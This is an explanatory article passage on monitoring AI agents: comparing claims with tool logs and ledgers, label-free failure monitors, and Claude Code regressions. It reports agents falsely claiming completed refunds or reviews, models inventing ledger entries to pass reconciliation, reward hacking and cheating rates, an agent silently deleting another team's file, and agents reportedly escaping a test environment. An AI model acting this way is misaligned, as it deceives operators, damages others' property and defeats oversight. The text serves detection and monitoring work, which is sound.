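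A fairer test would have repeated a fixed set of his January tasks every week with the same settings. Even this could miss a fault like the deletion bug, which a short test can't trigger if it never sits idle for an hour. On 6 April, while that bug was still active, two commenters in the same discussion pointed to an independent tracker of Claude Code's performance that showed no problem.

### A detector that had never fired before

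The report describes a script that searched Claude's messages for phrases such as "should I continue" and "not caused by my changes". When it found one, it stopped Claude from ending its turn and told it to carry on. The script fired 173 times from 8 to 25 March and had never fired before 8 March.

Benvanik says the script was unnecessary during the good period and that he added each phrase after a specific incident. The script may therefore not have existed during that period, in which case the count of zero only shows when he wrote it. He could check by running the finished list over the January and February messages he still has and counting matches per 1,000 messages. Even that comparison would favour the earlier period, because the phrases came from failures in the later one.

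The script must also raise some false alarms. It looks for "existing bug", "known issue" and "getting long" anywhere in a message, so it would fire even when Claude correctly reported an existing fault. One user in the forum discussion said Claude had found such faults in his projects and described them correctly. The script also changed what it was measuring, because each time it fired, Claude kept working and added more tool calls to the log.

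### Totals that don't add up

Some of the report's own totals are impossible. It divides the 173 firings into five categories, but the category counts add up to 149. It also lists firings by date for only some of the projects, and those counts add up to 176, which is more than the total for all projects.

For February, the report gives 5,608 prompts from the user but only 1,498 requests from Claude Code to the model. Each answered prompt needs at least one request, so if both counts were right, almost three quarters of the prompts went unanswered. More likely, most of February's requests are missing from the count, or the two figures come from different sets of files. The report warns that its January count is incomplete but gives no such warning for February. It then calculates from the February count that requests rose 80-fold in March, and attributes much of the rise to Claude's mistakes.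 Because so much of February is apparently missing, the 80-fold figure is a poor measure of the increase.

A smaller error shows how the size of a discrepancy can help identify its source. In the table of March requests, one row lists 2,474 requests by main agents and 539 by the helper agents they started. These add up to 3,013, but the table gives a total of 2,916. The difference of 97 equals the number of requests the report gives for January, so one column probably includes the January requests by mistake.

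The reads-per-edit figures may still be right. But a model compiled the report, and nobody seems to have checked its sums, so I would want a recount from the raw logs before relying on any single number.

### The reply on hidden reasoning

The report also argues that Claude's work got worse as Anthropic began to hide its reasoning text in March. According to the report, Claude was already reasoning much less by then, and hiding the text kept users from seeing this. In the Hacker News discussion, Vanik went further, saying Anthropic had hidden the text so that the affected customers would not notice. In Vanik's logs, all the reasoning was visible until 4 March and none from 12 March.

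Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News on 6 April under the username bcherny. He said that the setting hides the reasoning from the user interface but does not affect the reasoning itself. The setting also keeps the reasoning out of the transcripts on the user's computer, so a model that analyses them may conclude that no reasoning took place.

This answers the claim about March but not all of the report. Benvanik had found a way to estimate the length of hidden reasoning. Each block of reasoning carries a signature, a string of characters that stays in the log when the text is gone. In 7,146 blocks with both, the length of the signature and the length of the text had a correlation of 0.971. These are the resulting estimates for a typical block:

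| Period | Estimated length (characters) |
|---|---|
| 30 January to 8 February | 2,200 |
| Late February | 720 |
| 1 to 5 March | 560 |
| From 12 March, all text hidden | 600 |

The estimates support Cherny on one point, that hiding the reasoning text made no difference to its length. They also show that the length fell by about two thirds in February, when users could still read all of the reasoning. Cherny gave two possible reasons for the fall: the adaptive reasoning that arrived with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, and the medium default, which he dates to 3 March. Only adaptive reasoning arrived early enough to explain the February fall. Less reasoning is not necessarily worse, and Cherny said that letting the model decide how much to reason generally works better than a fixed budget.

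Later in the discussion, Cherny looked at five conversations that another user had reported. Anthropic's records showed that every request in this user's sessions was set to high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. This is better evidence than comparing February with March, because the user and the settings were the same. But the user had picked these conversations because they went wrong. To know how risky it is to skip reasoning, we would also need to know how often Claude skips it and gets the answer right. Cherny suggested switching off adaptive reasoning, but the user tried it and soon reported similar failures.

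### Which rules did the faults break?

Most of the signals so far are only improbable. A low number of reads, a phrase like "good stopping point" or an angry user can all occur when nothing is wrong with the model. Some of the faults at Anthropic did break stricter rules:

| Fault | Rule or pattern that a log could test | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong server | A short request goes to a server for short requests | Hard |
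| Wrong characters | An English answer contains no Thai unless the task calls for it | Soft |
| Missing best token | At temperature zero, Claude picks the likeliest token | Hard |
| Lower default effort | The amount of reasoning stays about the same | Soft |
| Repeated deletion | The software deletes old reasoning at most once after each idle hour | Hard |
| Word limits | The share of coding tasks that succeed stays about the same | Soft |

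Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, so any other choice is an error. At higher temperatures, an unlikely token may be a legitimate random choice, but the most likely token must still be among the candidates.

Checking this rule requires a separate calculation. In Anthropic's case, some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, and they produced different results for which token was most likely. A monitor that reused the faulty ranking could have missed the error.

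Thai characters in an English conversation may be correct, since the user may have asked how to say hello in Bangkok. They are almost certainly an error if the request had nothing to do with Thai. A sudden rise in Thai characters across thousands of English conversations would also be strong evidence of a fault, even if nobody could be sure about any one conversation.

All three hard constraints in the table apply to the software around the model. A request on the wrong server proves that the routing failed, but the answer may still be good. A change can also make answers worse without breaking any rule. During the four days of the word limits, for example, Claude's answers could have passed a length check every time while the code it wrote got worse.

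Some rules of this kind also need exceptions, such as a rule that the model the user requested must be the one that answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes tests of Claude Fable 5 with an optional setting that sent Claude Opus 4.8 any question Fable 5 refused. With this setting, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored 55.56% when its refusals were counted as failures. A log therefore has to record which model gave each answer, so that one model's answers are not attributed to another.

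### Checking a service without reading conversations

An operator can test several of these rules without reading what anyone wrote. To detect the routing bug, the operator needs to log only the type of request and the type of server. A daily count of mismatches could have revealed the problem on 5 August, when it affected 0.8% of requests, instead of weeks later. To detect the wrong characters, a program could count the letters from each alphabet in an answer and store only the counts. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its software release process.

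The deletion bug also showed up in the technical data. Claude Code normally saves money by temporarily storing the earlier part of a conversation in a cache, so that the service does not have to process it again. Because the bug kept changing the history, later requests could no longer use the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. Cache misses are normal after an idle hour, but a long run of them while the user is working is unusual. A chart of costs could therefore have pointed to the quality problem.

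For the other changes, engineers could store the software version, effort setting and version of the standing instructions with every request, then check whether complaints cluster around a particular version or setting. Some of this information would also help users. InfoQ (2026) quotes one who asked Anthropic to at least tell people when the instructions change.

Other checks need the text itself, because a cache record doesn't show whether Claude contradicted itself or broke a working program. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not sent in as feedback. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that in 2025 these limits kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to find or reproduce the bugs. Reported conversations help engineers find a cause, but they can't show how common a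 fault is, because people mostly report the bad ones.

As a result, neither side had the whole record. Vanik could read every message and tool call but could not see which server had answered or, after early March, the text of the reasoning. Anthropic had the technical data but could not freely read the messages. Cherny matched invented facts with missing reasoning because a user had chosen to send him the conversations.

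Old logs are also easy to lose. In the Hacker News discussion, Vanik said that Claude Code deleted its local logs after 20 days by default, so most people who became suspicious in late March had no record of early February to compare with. Claude had deleted most of his own January logs. An operator can delete conversations on schedule but keep the daily counts, which avoids some of this loss without keeping private text for longer.

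## Which contradictions can an agent's log contain?

Vanik's files recorded both what Claude told him and the tool calls it made. An agent usually leaves a third record too, in the outside systems that its calls are meant to change. When an agent tells a customer "I've refunded your €80", an operator can compare three things:

- the message, which contains the claim
- the tool log, which shows whether the agent sent a refund request and what came back
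- the payment company's ledger, which shows whether any money moved

The messages, tool calls and tool results of one run make up its trajectory. Comparing a trajectory with the ledger can show that the three records can't all be right, but not whether the customer deserved a refund.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the database contains no such refund. Advani calls this a false success. These are the main mismatches to look for, each with an innocent explanation to rule out first:

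| Mismatch | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claim without a call | The agent reports a refund but never requested one | A helper agent requested it, in a separate log |
| Call without an effect | The refund call succeeds but no money moves | The payment is still pending |
| Effect without a call | Money moves but no agent requested it | An employee issued the refund by hand |
| Impossible order | The agent reports a test result before the test ends | Two computers' clocks differ |
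| Duplicate action | One order gets two refunds | The customer returned two items separately |
| Broken budget | The agent spends more money or time than its limit | Somebody raised the limit that day |

Time needs the same care as doctors' working hours. Ten helper agents working in parallel can use 30 hours of computing in one afternoon.

A tool's success message does not prove that an action had its intended effect, because the message may only record an attempt. Leth (2026), in *The model will tell you it worked when it didn’t*, describes a feature of his website that notified search engines of changed pages and reported how many it had submitted. It counted attempts, all of which the search service was rejecting. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes four Claude agents that tried to send about 300 emails to charities and journalists in two weeks. Only a few dozen reached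 anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

A log can show an agent claiming to see something that no earlier tool result contains. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent making a booking clicked on a page, skipped the snapshot that would have shown the result, and said it could see the reservation details. It then relied on the unconfirmed booking in later steps. A program can catch this by checking that every "I can see" follows a tool result that contains the page. In the same study, an agent's email mentioned an attached handbook, but the call that sent the email had no attachment.

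### A day of refunds

Here is an invented day at an online shop where an agent handles refunds. Each row is a separate run.

| Run | Order | Price paid | Refund the agent reported | Refund calls | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 501 | €80 | €80 | €80 | €80 |
| 2 | 502 | €45 | €45 | None | €0 |
| 3 | 503 | €120 | €120 | €120 | €0 |
| 4 | 504 | €60 | €60 | €60 | €60 |
| 5 | 504 | €60 | €60 | €60 | €60 |
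| 6 | 505 | €30 | €30 | €30, then €30 again | €60 |
| Total | | | €395 | €380 | €260 |

The agent reported €395 in refunds, but the ledger shows only €260. If the ledger is complete, at least €135 of the reported refunds never happened. Each of the six final messages looks fine on its own, because a customer asked for money back and the agent politely confirmed a refund of the full price.

The real shortfall is €165. In run 2, the agent never requested the refund. In run 3, the payment company accepted the request but later rejected it because the customer's card had expired. The total understates this shortfall because order 505 received €30 too much. In run 6, the first call timed out even though the payment company had carried it out, so the agent tried again.

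The two refunds for order 504 don't affect the gap, because each run reported a refund that took place. The customer had written twice, by email and by chat. To find this error, the shop has to add up the refunds for each order and compare the total with the price. For orders 504 and 505, the total was twice what the customer had paid. "Refunds never exceed the price" is a hard constraint if the shop pays no compensation on top, whereas "one refund per order" is only a soft expectation.

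Many payment services accept a unique key with each request and ignore a second request with the same key. This would have prevented the duplicate in run 6 but would not have helped in run 5 if each run created its own key. The shop should therefore base the key on the order and the returned item.

The choice of record also matters when checking a spending limit. If the agent may refund at most €300 a day, the ledger's total of €260 is within the limit, but the agent requested €380. The shop should therefore check the agent's calls against the limit. It should also match refunds by reference number rather than date, since a refund requested just before midnight may enter the ledger the next day.

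### Actions that never happened

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The model often described actions it had not taken. In one conversation, it wrote that it had run code on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer, which it had no way of doing. A reader can tell that this claim is false from a list of the model's tools, without knowing the right numbers.

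Newer models still make such claims. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service, and compared each agent's final report with its tool log. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool result. Even by this generous standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose that it had missed files.

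These two kinds of misleading report need different checks. Comparing claims with calls would catch all 36 misleading reports from Claude Opus 5, because each contained an explicit false claim. It would catch only 8 of the 62 from Grok 4.6, which usually did not mention the gap. To catch the other 54, an operator needs the list of files the user asked for.

Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file, so the false claims concealed real failures. Checking an agent's claims against its logs works only if the logs are complete. Claude Fable 5 handed part of the work to helper agents in 44 of 100 runs, and many of its true claims would look false without the helpers' logs.

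An action missing from an agent's report is not always a sign of trouble. Pipeline Mag's *The Coding Agent's Self-Report Covers One Action in Eleven* (2026), an AI-written article, summarises a study of 5,851 real coding sessions in which the agents' closing reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A useful summary leaves out most steps, and the researchers did not conclude that the reports were false. Instead of flagging every omission, an operator could list the actions that a report must mention, such as deleting a file or spending money.

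Advani measured false success among customer-service agents in simulated tasks, where software could check the final state of the database. The agent wrongly claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. Because most tasks succeeded, this was about one run in ten overall. In a separate test of older models on personal apps, the share was 75.8% of failures, counting only runs in which the agent explicitly reported success or failure. (How well monitors can find such runs without access to the database is a separate question.)

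Asking the agent afterwards may not help. The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

### Keeping a company's books

An agent that keeps accounts writes one of the records that an operator would use to check it. In 2025, the company Penrose tested how well language models keep accounts with AccountingBench, in which they closed the books of a real software company month after month. A human accountant's books provided the right answers. Members of the benchmark's team described the set-up in a Hacker News discussion reproduced on the site frontpage. The models started with eight months of past transactions as examples, could query the data and write their own tools, and began each month with a fresh context.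 They then had to reconcile the ledger with the bank statements, allowing for payments still in progress.

Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes Penrose's finding that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month but later differed by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

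There is good evidence that errors built up. One month's wrong closing balance became the next month's opening balance, and a team member described an opening balance that differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. Typical runs may have been less accurate than the published chart shows, because Penrose ran each experiment three times and plotted the run with the highest final accuracy.

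The models often passed the reconciliation check even when their books were wrong. Penrose explains that a model could do this by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones", both of which Penrose had explicitly forbidden. In one log entry, a model struggling with sign errors decided to "find a historical transaction that would make up the difference", which is better evidence of pulling in unrelated transactions than of inventing them. According to a team member, instructions against gaming the check helped at first, but the models eventually ignored them. Human bookkeepers sometimes force accounts to balance too, with what accountants call a plug entry.

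Newer tests suggest that bookkeeping is still difficult for language models. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* describes FinBalance, which compares the balance sheet a model reports with one that software rebuilds from the model's own entries. The two often differ significantly. An operator could run this check without knowing the right answers. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026), from a company that sells accounting software, reports that no model scored above 85% on its accounting tasks. Neither result shows whether current models would still drift as far over several months.

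### Why a visible check loses value

AccountingBench shows what can happen when an agent can see a check and change the figures the check uses. Suppose agents close 1,000 sets of monthly accounts and get 100 wrong, and a reconciliation check flags 90 of the wrong sets and none of the correct ones. Then 910 sets pass, and only 10 of those (about 1%) are wrong.

If the agents see the check and add false entries until 80 of the 90 flagged sets also pass, the pass rate rises from 91% to 99%. But 90 of the 990 sets that pass, or about 9%, are now wrong. An operator who saw only the pass rate would think the agents had improved. A pass is now weaker evidence that a set is correct, though a failed check still proves as much as before, since it means the ledger and the statement disagree.

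In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested agents from six leading models on tasks with visible tests. When the instructions said that work passing these tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Among those that saw a cheat rejected by an AI reviewer, 34% still cheated. An operator who lets agents read each other's logs should therefore remove failed cheats from the shared copy and keep them in a separate copy for investigators.

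The best source for current rates of cheating is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring software, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The table shows eight of the 20 models. The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

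| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Checking that the other team's files were still there would have caught the deletion, even though a check of the free space would have passed.

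The choice of model clearly matters a lot, but these percentages aren't the rates to expect in everyday work, because the scenarios probably offer more opportunities to cheat than most real tasks do. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. An operator can similarly keep some checks out of the agent's instructions and workspace.

### Records that the agent cannot write

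An operator should base reconciliation on records that the agent cannot edit. For refunds, the best record is the payment company's ledger, which the agent can add to only by moving money. For emails, it is the mail server's delivery record, and for work on a computer, it is a log of opened files and executed programs, stored where the agent has no access. The tool log is also good evidence if the software that passes on the agent's tool calls writes it. If the log is an ordinary file in the agent's workspace, the agent could change it. The agent's final report, its notes and any account book it keeps are claims to check.

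In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), researchers gave coding agents a workspace containing a file with the same name as a software module, so that a program could run the file by mistake. This happened in 62 trials, but the agents' final reports mentioned the security problem in only 13. One agent said the file had never run, but the independent log showed 19 runs.

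The file left a marker in the workspace when it ran, but some agents deleted or overwrote the marker. An operator who checked only the finished workspace would have missed that the file had run. In another trial, the file did not run, but an agent wrote its own report in the marker's place, so the same operator might have raised a false alarm. In both kinds of case, the independent logs showed whether the file had run.

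One record that the agent can't edit is not always enough. In AccountingBench, the models could not change the bank statement, but they could change the ledger until the two totals matched. Comparing individual entries is safer than comparing totals. Each cash entry in the ledger should match exactly one bank transaction, with the same amount and a plausible date. An invented payment would have no matching transaction, and a payment reused from an earlier month would match a transaction already paired with another entry. Some entries involve no cash, such as the falling value of a computer, and an accountant needs another document to check these, such as the original purchase invoice.

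Outside records may also make false claims less common. In Advani's telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of failures. But the telecom tasks also differed from the airline and retail tasks in other ways, and Advani says more such environments would be needed to establish the cause.

A record is out of an agent's reach only while the access controls work. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Operators should therefore test whether an agent can change the records they rely on.

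An outside record can also repeat the agent's mistake, as the bank statement did when the company paid a misread invoice. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, the shop will find the error only by also comparing the account that received the money with the one that paid for the order.

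## How many failed agent runs do label-free monitors find?

A monitor can catch an agent's false refund claim by comparing the agent's records. But an agent can also fail by politely giving up, and then its records may all agree. To measure how many of these failures a monitor finds, researchers need runs with known outcomes, even if the monitor never uses those outcomes. Naagarajan and Streif built a collection of such runs called SILENT-Bench. On one part of it, their monitor found 56% of failed runs when set to flag about 10% of successful ones.

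The runs come from τ-bench, an existing test in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer of an airline or an online shop. Software judges each run by the final state of the database, so a run fails if the agent did not make the right changes, even if the conversation went well. The main set has 660 runs, of which 64 succeeded and 596 failed.

### How the monitor works

Before an agent acts, its language model turns the conversation so far into a long list of numbers, called its internal state. For the main agent in SILENT-Bench, the list has 4,096 numbers. The monitor uses successful runs to calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number. It then scores each step of a new run by how far its numbers h lie from those means:

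step score = √( average of ((h − μ)/σ)² over all the numbers )

If every number is two standard deviations from its mean, the step scores 2. The run's score is that of its most unusual step.

Naagarajan and Streif call the monitor label-free because it uses no labeled failures. It does need some runs that somebody knows were successful, which they call trusted successes. They compared it with several simpler monitors:

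| What the monitor uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Internal states | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Tool errors (on a separate set of 165 runs) | 0.684 |
| Repeated tool calls or text | 0.670 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Similarity of the text to successful runs | 0.551 |
| A language model's verdict on the transcript | 0.433 |

Counting steps did surprisingly well, but mostly on the airline tasks, where failing agents tended to work longer before stopping. Its AUROC was 0.769 on those tasks and 0.585 on the retail tasks. The internal states predicted failure about equally well on both. Some of their success also came from run length, since their AUROC fell from 0.787 to 0.679 after adjusting for it. With only 64 successes, the 95% confidence interval for the unadjusted AUROC runs from 0.708 to 0.857, so the advantage over counting steps may be small.

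The language-model judge, Mistral-Small-24B, labeled 99% of the runs as failures. It was right about 90% of the time because about 90% of the runs had failed, but its labels did not help distinguish failed runs from successful ones. Naagarajan and Streif got the AUROC of 0.433 by ranking the runs by the probability of failure the judge assigned. They tested only one judge with one prompt. Still, the task may be impossible from the transcript alone, since some requests need no change to the database and a successful run can end with the same hand-off to a human as a failed one.

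### From AUROC to failures found

The 56% recall comes from the separate set of 165 runs, which had 144 failures and 21 successes. The monitor raised two false alarms at that setting, so its false alarm rate is very uncertain. Adding the text and tool-error signals raised recall to 63%.

The text signal alone also found 63% of these failures, but GPT-4o played the customer in this set. When a smaller open model played the customer instead, the text monitor's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the AUROC from internal states rose slightly, from 0.781 to 0.810. A text monitor that works with simulated customers may therefore do much worse with real ones.

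Many of the failed runs also contained a tool error, which an operator could find without a special monitor. Naagarajan and Streif removed all such runs from a pool of airline and retail runs, leaving 73 failures and 62 successes. On the remaining runs, the AUROC of the internal states fell to 0.624, with an interval from 0.523 to 0.720. This is the fairest figure for silent failures, and it is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

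To use this monitor, an operator needs access to the model's internal states. Operators have that access when they run an open model on their own computers, but companies that sell access to a model usually return only its text. The operator also needs a reference set of known successes, which is easier to get. In one test, detection worked almost as well with only five successes, or when 30% of the reference set was failures included by mistake.

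The agents were also weak by current standards. The main one, Llama-3.1-8B, is a small model that succeeded in about one run in ten. A larger version with 70 billion parameters succeeded in 11 of 50 airline runs, too few to show whether size matters. The eight newer model families that Advani studied succeeded in 82% of runs on a later version of the same test, and their failures may look quite different. Naagarajan and Streif gave four small and medium-sized models arithmetic problems, where a silent failure is a confident wrong answer, and the AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.81.

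### Why an omission contradicts nothing

Naagarajan and Streif also looked for the step at which each run failed. They replayed the run on a fresh copy of the database and checked, at each point, whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. In 66 of the 596 failures (11%), they found a step that made this impossible, which they call the decisive step. An agent might take such a step by canceling the wrong booking.

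The other 530 failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped when it could still have achieved the goal. In one airline run, the agent thought about the request, looked up the customer's details, thought again and transferred the customer to a human without making the change the customer needed. The run contains no error, and the agent was courteous throughout.

In a run like this, the agent says it is transferring the customer, the tool log shows the transfer, and the database shows an unchanged booking. All three are true, and they don't contradict each other because the agent neither changed the booking nor claimed to have changed it.

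An operator can still compare the customer's request with the outcome. But a request for a change that leads to no change isn't necessarily a failure, because the airline's rules may require the agent to refuse. So the operator can watch the share of requests that end in a hand-off. If it jumps from 10% to 30% in a week, somebody should read a sample of those conversations.

Monitors that look for loops also have difficulty detecting omissions, because an agent that stops early has little time to repeat itself. A detector of repeated tool calls found repetition in only 27% of failed runs, and in 14% of successful ones.

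Omissions can also make finding where a run went wrong seem easier than it is. An omission has no decisive step, so by convention SILENT-Bench marks the point where the agent gave up, usually at or near the end of the run. On three sets of runs, always picking the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. On failures with a verified decisive step, rules based only on position did no better than chance.

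Omissions are much more common with some tasks and agents than with others. For the same agent, 36% of airline failures and 2% of retail failures had a verified decisive step. The share was 87% for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks and 8% for a coding agent. Checks for wrong actions are therefore likely to find a much larger share of failures in some services than in others.

### Which other studies used labels?

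Three other studies seem to give better results, but some of their monitors learned from labels, and each study defines failure differently. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) covers systems in which several agents work together. Advani trained monitors to find false successes, such as the airline refund that never happened. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) is about detecting insecure code written by coding agents.

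| Study | Monitor | Labels it used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues | Classifier | Normal and abnormal runs | 98% accuracy |
| Pathak and colleagues | Model of normal behaviour | Normal runs only | 96% accuracy |
| Pathak and colleagues | Grouping of similar runs | None in training | 85% accuracy |
| Advani | Classifier based on words | False and real successes | AUROC 0.83 |
| Advani | Language-model judge | None | AUROC 0.64 at best |
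| Bai and colleagues | Automatic security checks | None for each new case | 67% precision |

The 98% in the first row comes from a stock market assistant. Pathak and colleagues labeled a run abnormal if it contained an error, left the path an expert had set, or used any agent or tool more than once. Their monitors received, among other things, the number of tool calls and steps in each run. Those counts largely show whether an agent repeated itself, so the monitors were partly recovering the labeling rule. The rule is also a strange definition of failure, since a question about two share prices could reasonably need the same tool twice. Runs labeled abnormal because an error appeared in the trace were not silent failures either.

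The abnormal runs that the monitors missed are probably more like real silent failures than the ones they caught. The classifier missed 13 of the 438 abnormal runs in its test, and the model of normal behaviour missed the same 13 and three more. Many of the missed runs were short and took a wrong path without a loop or an error, so they looked much like normal ones.

The paper also gives an impossible total of 4,275 stock market runs, since the 1,804 normal and 2,921 abnormal runs it lists add up to 4,725. Two digits of the total were evidently swapped, because the published results match the larger figure. The classifier's recall and precision imply 13 missed runs and one false alarm. Fourteen errors at 98.03% accuracy mean a test set of about 710 runs. The test set was 15% of all runs, so the total must be about 4,730.

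### False successes and misleading closing messages

Advani's classifier counts words and word pairs in the agent's closing message. Advani trained it on labeled examples, and it reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. When it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new service raised it to between 0.79 and 0.83. An operator would therefore need to label some conversations for each new use.

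He also tried five language models as judges, with five different prompts. The best result, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the closing message removed from its input. Giving it the full specification of the task did not help. Confident language seemed to lower the judges' failure scores. They gave much higher scores to failed runs in which the agent reported the failure than to those in which it claimed success. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, so a current model might do better.

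Advani reports that flagging 10% of runs finds 72% of false successes with the classifier but only 13% with the best judge. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The share of runs that were false successes follows from the published figures:

share of false successes = share flagged × precision ÷ recall

For the classifier, this gives 10% × 50% ÷ 72%, or about 7%. For the judge, it gives 10% × 58% ÷ 13%, or about 45%, because Advani tested it on a set with nearly equal numbers of false and real successes. If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of them. The judge still did poorly, since its 58% precision is not much better than the 45% it would get by flagging runs at random. The AUROCs are a better way to compare the classifier and the judge.

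On the personal-app tasks, where Advani used only the list of calls, reading a lot of data and changing nothing before reporting success was a strong sign of false success. An operator could turn this into a label-free rule that if a task requires a change, a successful run must contain a call that makes one. GPT-4o reached an AUROC of only 0.54 even after Advani told it about this rule, so an ordinary program would probably check this better.

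### 170 insecure repairs

Bai and colleagues ran seven coding-agent systems on 150 tasks that called for secure code and got 1,030 usable runs. In 252 cases, the code passed its functional tests but automatic security checks flagged it as insecure. A human reviewer confirmed 170 of these. The checks could find them without being given the right repair, because some commands are dangerous in almost any program that passes a user's input to them. In one case, the agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but left in place the command that let an attacker run code.

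The researchers chose tasks partly to find new kinds of failure, so the 170 cases show what silent failures in code look like but not how common they are. Recall is unknown because the researchers did not review the code that the security checks had passed. The human verdicts are also uncertain, since a second reviewer agreed with the first on 28 of 35 cases about whether the failure was real, partial or a false alarm.

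In 48% of the confirmed failures, the agent left out a security measure that the task needed. In another 31%, it introduced a new weakness, and in the remaining 21% it tried to protect the code but did it badly. Bai and colleagues also call the first group omissions, but they mean missing protection rather than an unfinished task.

Some of the systems had a second agent review the code, but it rarely noticed the problem. This fits with the overlap between systems, since 107 of the 170 failures were on tasks where at least three of them had left the same type of weakness. All seven used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so they probably made many of the same errors. They also received similar instructions, which may explain part of the overlap.

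### Eight weeks with a live agent system

All these studies used tests or simulated users. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes failures in a working system, a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, keeps notes and sends its owner messages such as news digests. Over eight weeks in spring 2026, Wu documented 22 failures that occurred while every automatic indicator looked normal. They went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days.

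In one incident, the assistant sent its owner a false news report. The chain of events was as follows:

1. A badly encoded character in a saved web page cut short a request to a language model.
2. The server rejected the request and returned an error message.
3. A fault in the logging code put the error message where a summary of the notes should have been.
4. A language model, asked to find trends in the summaries, wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
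5. The assistant sent the analysis to its owner as part of a routine digest.

No such crisis had happened. The error would have been hard to catch in the final text, which was fluent and plausible, but easy to catch one step earlier, because a summary of someone's notes should almost never consist of "HTTP Error 400". The most important repair was a small change that sent diagnostic messages to a separate channel.

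Comparing the number of messages received with the number of replies delivered would have exposed the 13-hour failure. The agent had saved notes under a file name that the system reserved for another purpose. This made it answer every message with a short code, which the system removed, so the owner received nothing.

In the longest failure, the computer's security settings blocked scheduled backups to an external drive for 60 days. They also blocked several diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. An empty result should count as evidence only if the tool had permission to access what it was checking.

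As with the gate for the coffee brand's ordering agent, passes from some of the system's own checks were not evidence that anything worked. The program that ran the checks looked for their code in one field of a configuration file, but 67 checks had it in a field with another name. For months, the program ran nothing for those checks and recorded a pass each time. Wu discovered this when a new check still passed after Wu deliberately broke the rule it was supposed to enforce.

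### What did the checks prevent?

By the end of the study, the system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour. Even so, a person found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output and noticing something odd, such as a missing message or a digest that seemed shallow.

Wu examined 15 of the incidents more closely. The existing checks gave full warning of none of them and partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the checks missed the incident because nobody had thought of that kind of problem. Checks added afterwards fully or partly blocked 13 of the 15 (87%) from happening again.

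The zero is weaker evidence against the checks than it seems, because the audit can't show how many failures they prevented. Wu's list contains only failures that had already gone unnoticed. If a check had warned about a problem in time, somebody could have fixed it, and it wouldn't be on the list. Wu makes this point about the software tests, but it applies to the other checks too.

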